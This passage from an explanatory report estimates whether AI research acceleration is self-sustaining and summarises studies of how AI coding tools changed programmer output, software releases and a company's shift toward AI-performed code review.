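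One of the numbers is the return to research, which corresponds to r above. They set it at 1 because AI software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Another is how much more capable models become as software gets more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They set this second number at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

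The remaining number is how much each extra point speeds up research, which almost nobody has measured. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a model scoring one point higher would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the product of the three numbers to reach about 1 (1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1).

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools hadn't clearly made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, but meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. They also think the fourfold figure is probably much too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, although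 the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, so the reported 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

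Acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as making training programs run faster. Even there, if a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, no researcher can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that end when the easy parts have been improved.

They also warn that acceleration could turn a small difference in technical skill between AI companies into a large difference in power. Minds of nearly equal ability could then differ greatly in capability, as they did at Omdurman and in Tasmania.

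### Writing code and releasing software

Software companies offer the clearest view so far of what happens when one part of a job suddenly takes much less work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared programmers who had started using AI with similar programmers from a year earlier.

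| What they counted | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The programmers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but released only 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this gap with the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human work needed at the next, which makes the two strong complements. At that elasticity, and with equal weights, unlimited AI output could raise a stage's result by only 26 percent.

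Customers were another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces they examined and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps didn't increase. Many of the extra apps may not have been very good, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers.

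Some of the gap between code and releases comes from the tools themselves. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the most independent coding agents can't release software. Demirer told him that companies could use smaller teams and move people to the stages where work piles up. These changes in how people organise work don't require better AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company as it made such changes. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They can't be sure of the exact size because the engineers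 chose when to start using it.

Total pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The company dealt with this mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went through without human review. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often.

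The code didn't obviously get worse. Engineers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, although this wouldn't reveal every fault or show whether the code will be hard to maintain. So human review was a bottleneck, but the company could partly remove it by trusting machines with more of the work.

The benefits of that decision took time to appear. Engineers submitted only about 12 percent more pull requests when they first started using AI, but twice as many after about nine months. In older parts of the company's code, some of which dated from 2012, He and colleagues found no clear gain. Computers had a similarly slow start. Companies invested heavily in them from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also trained their staff and reorganised the work.
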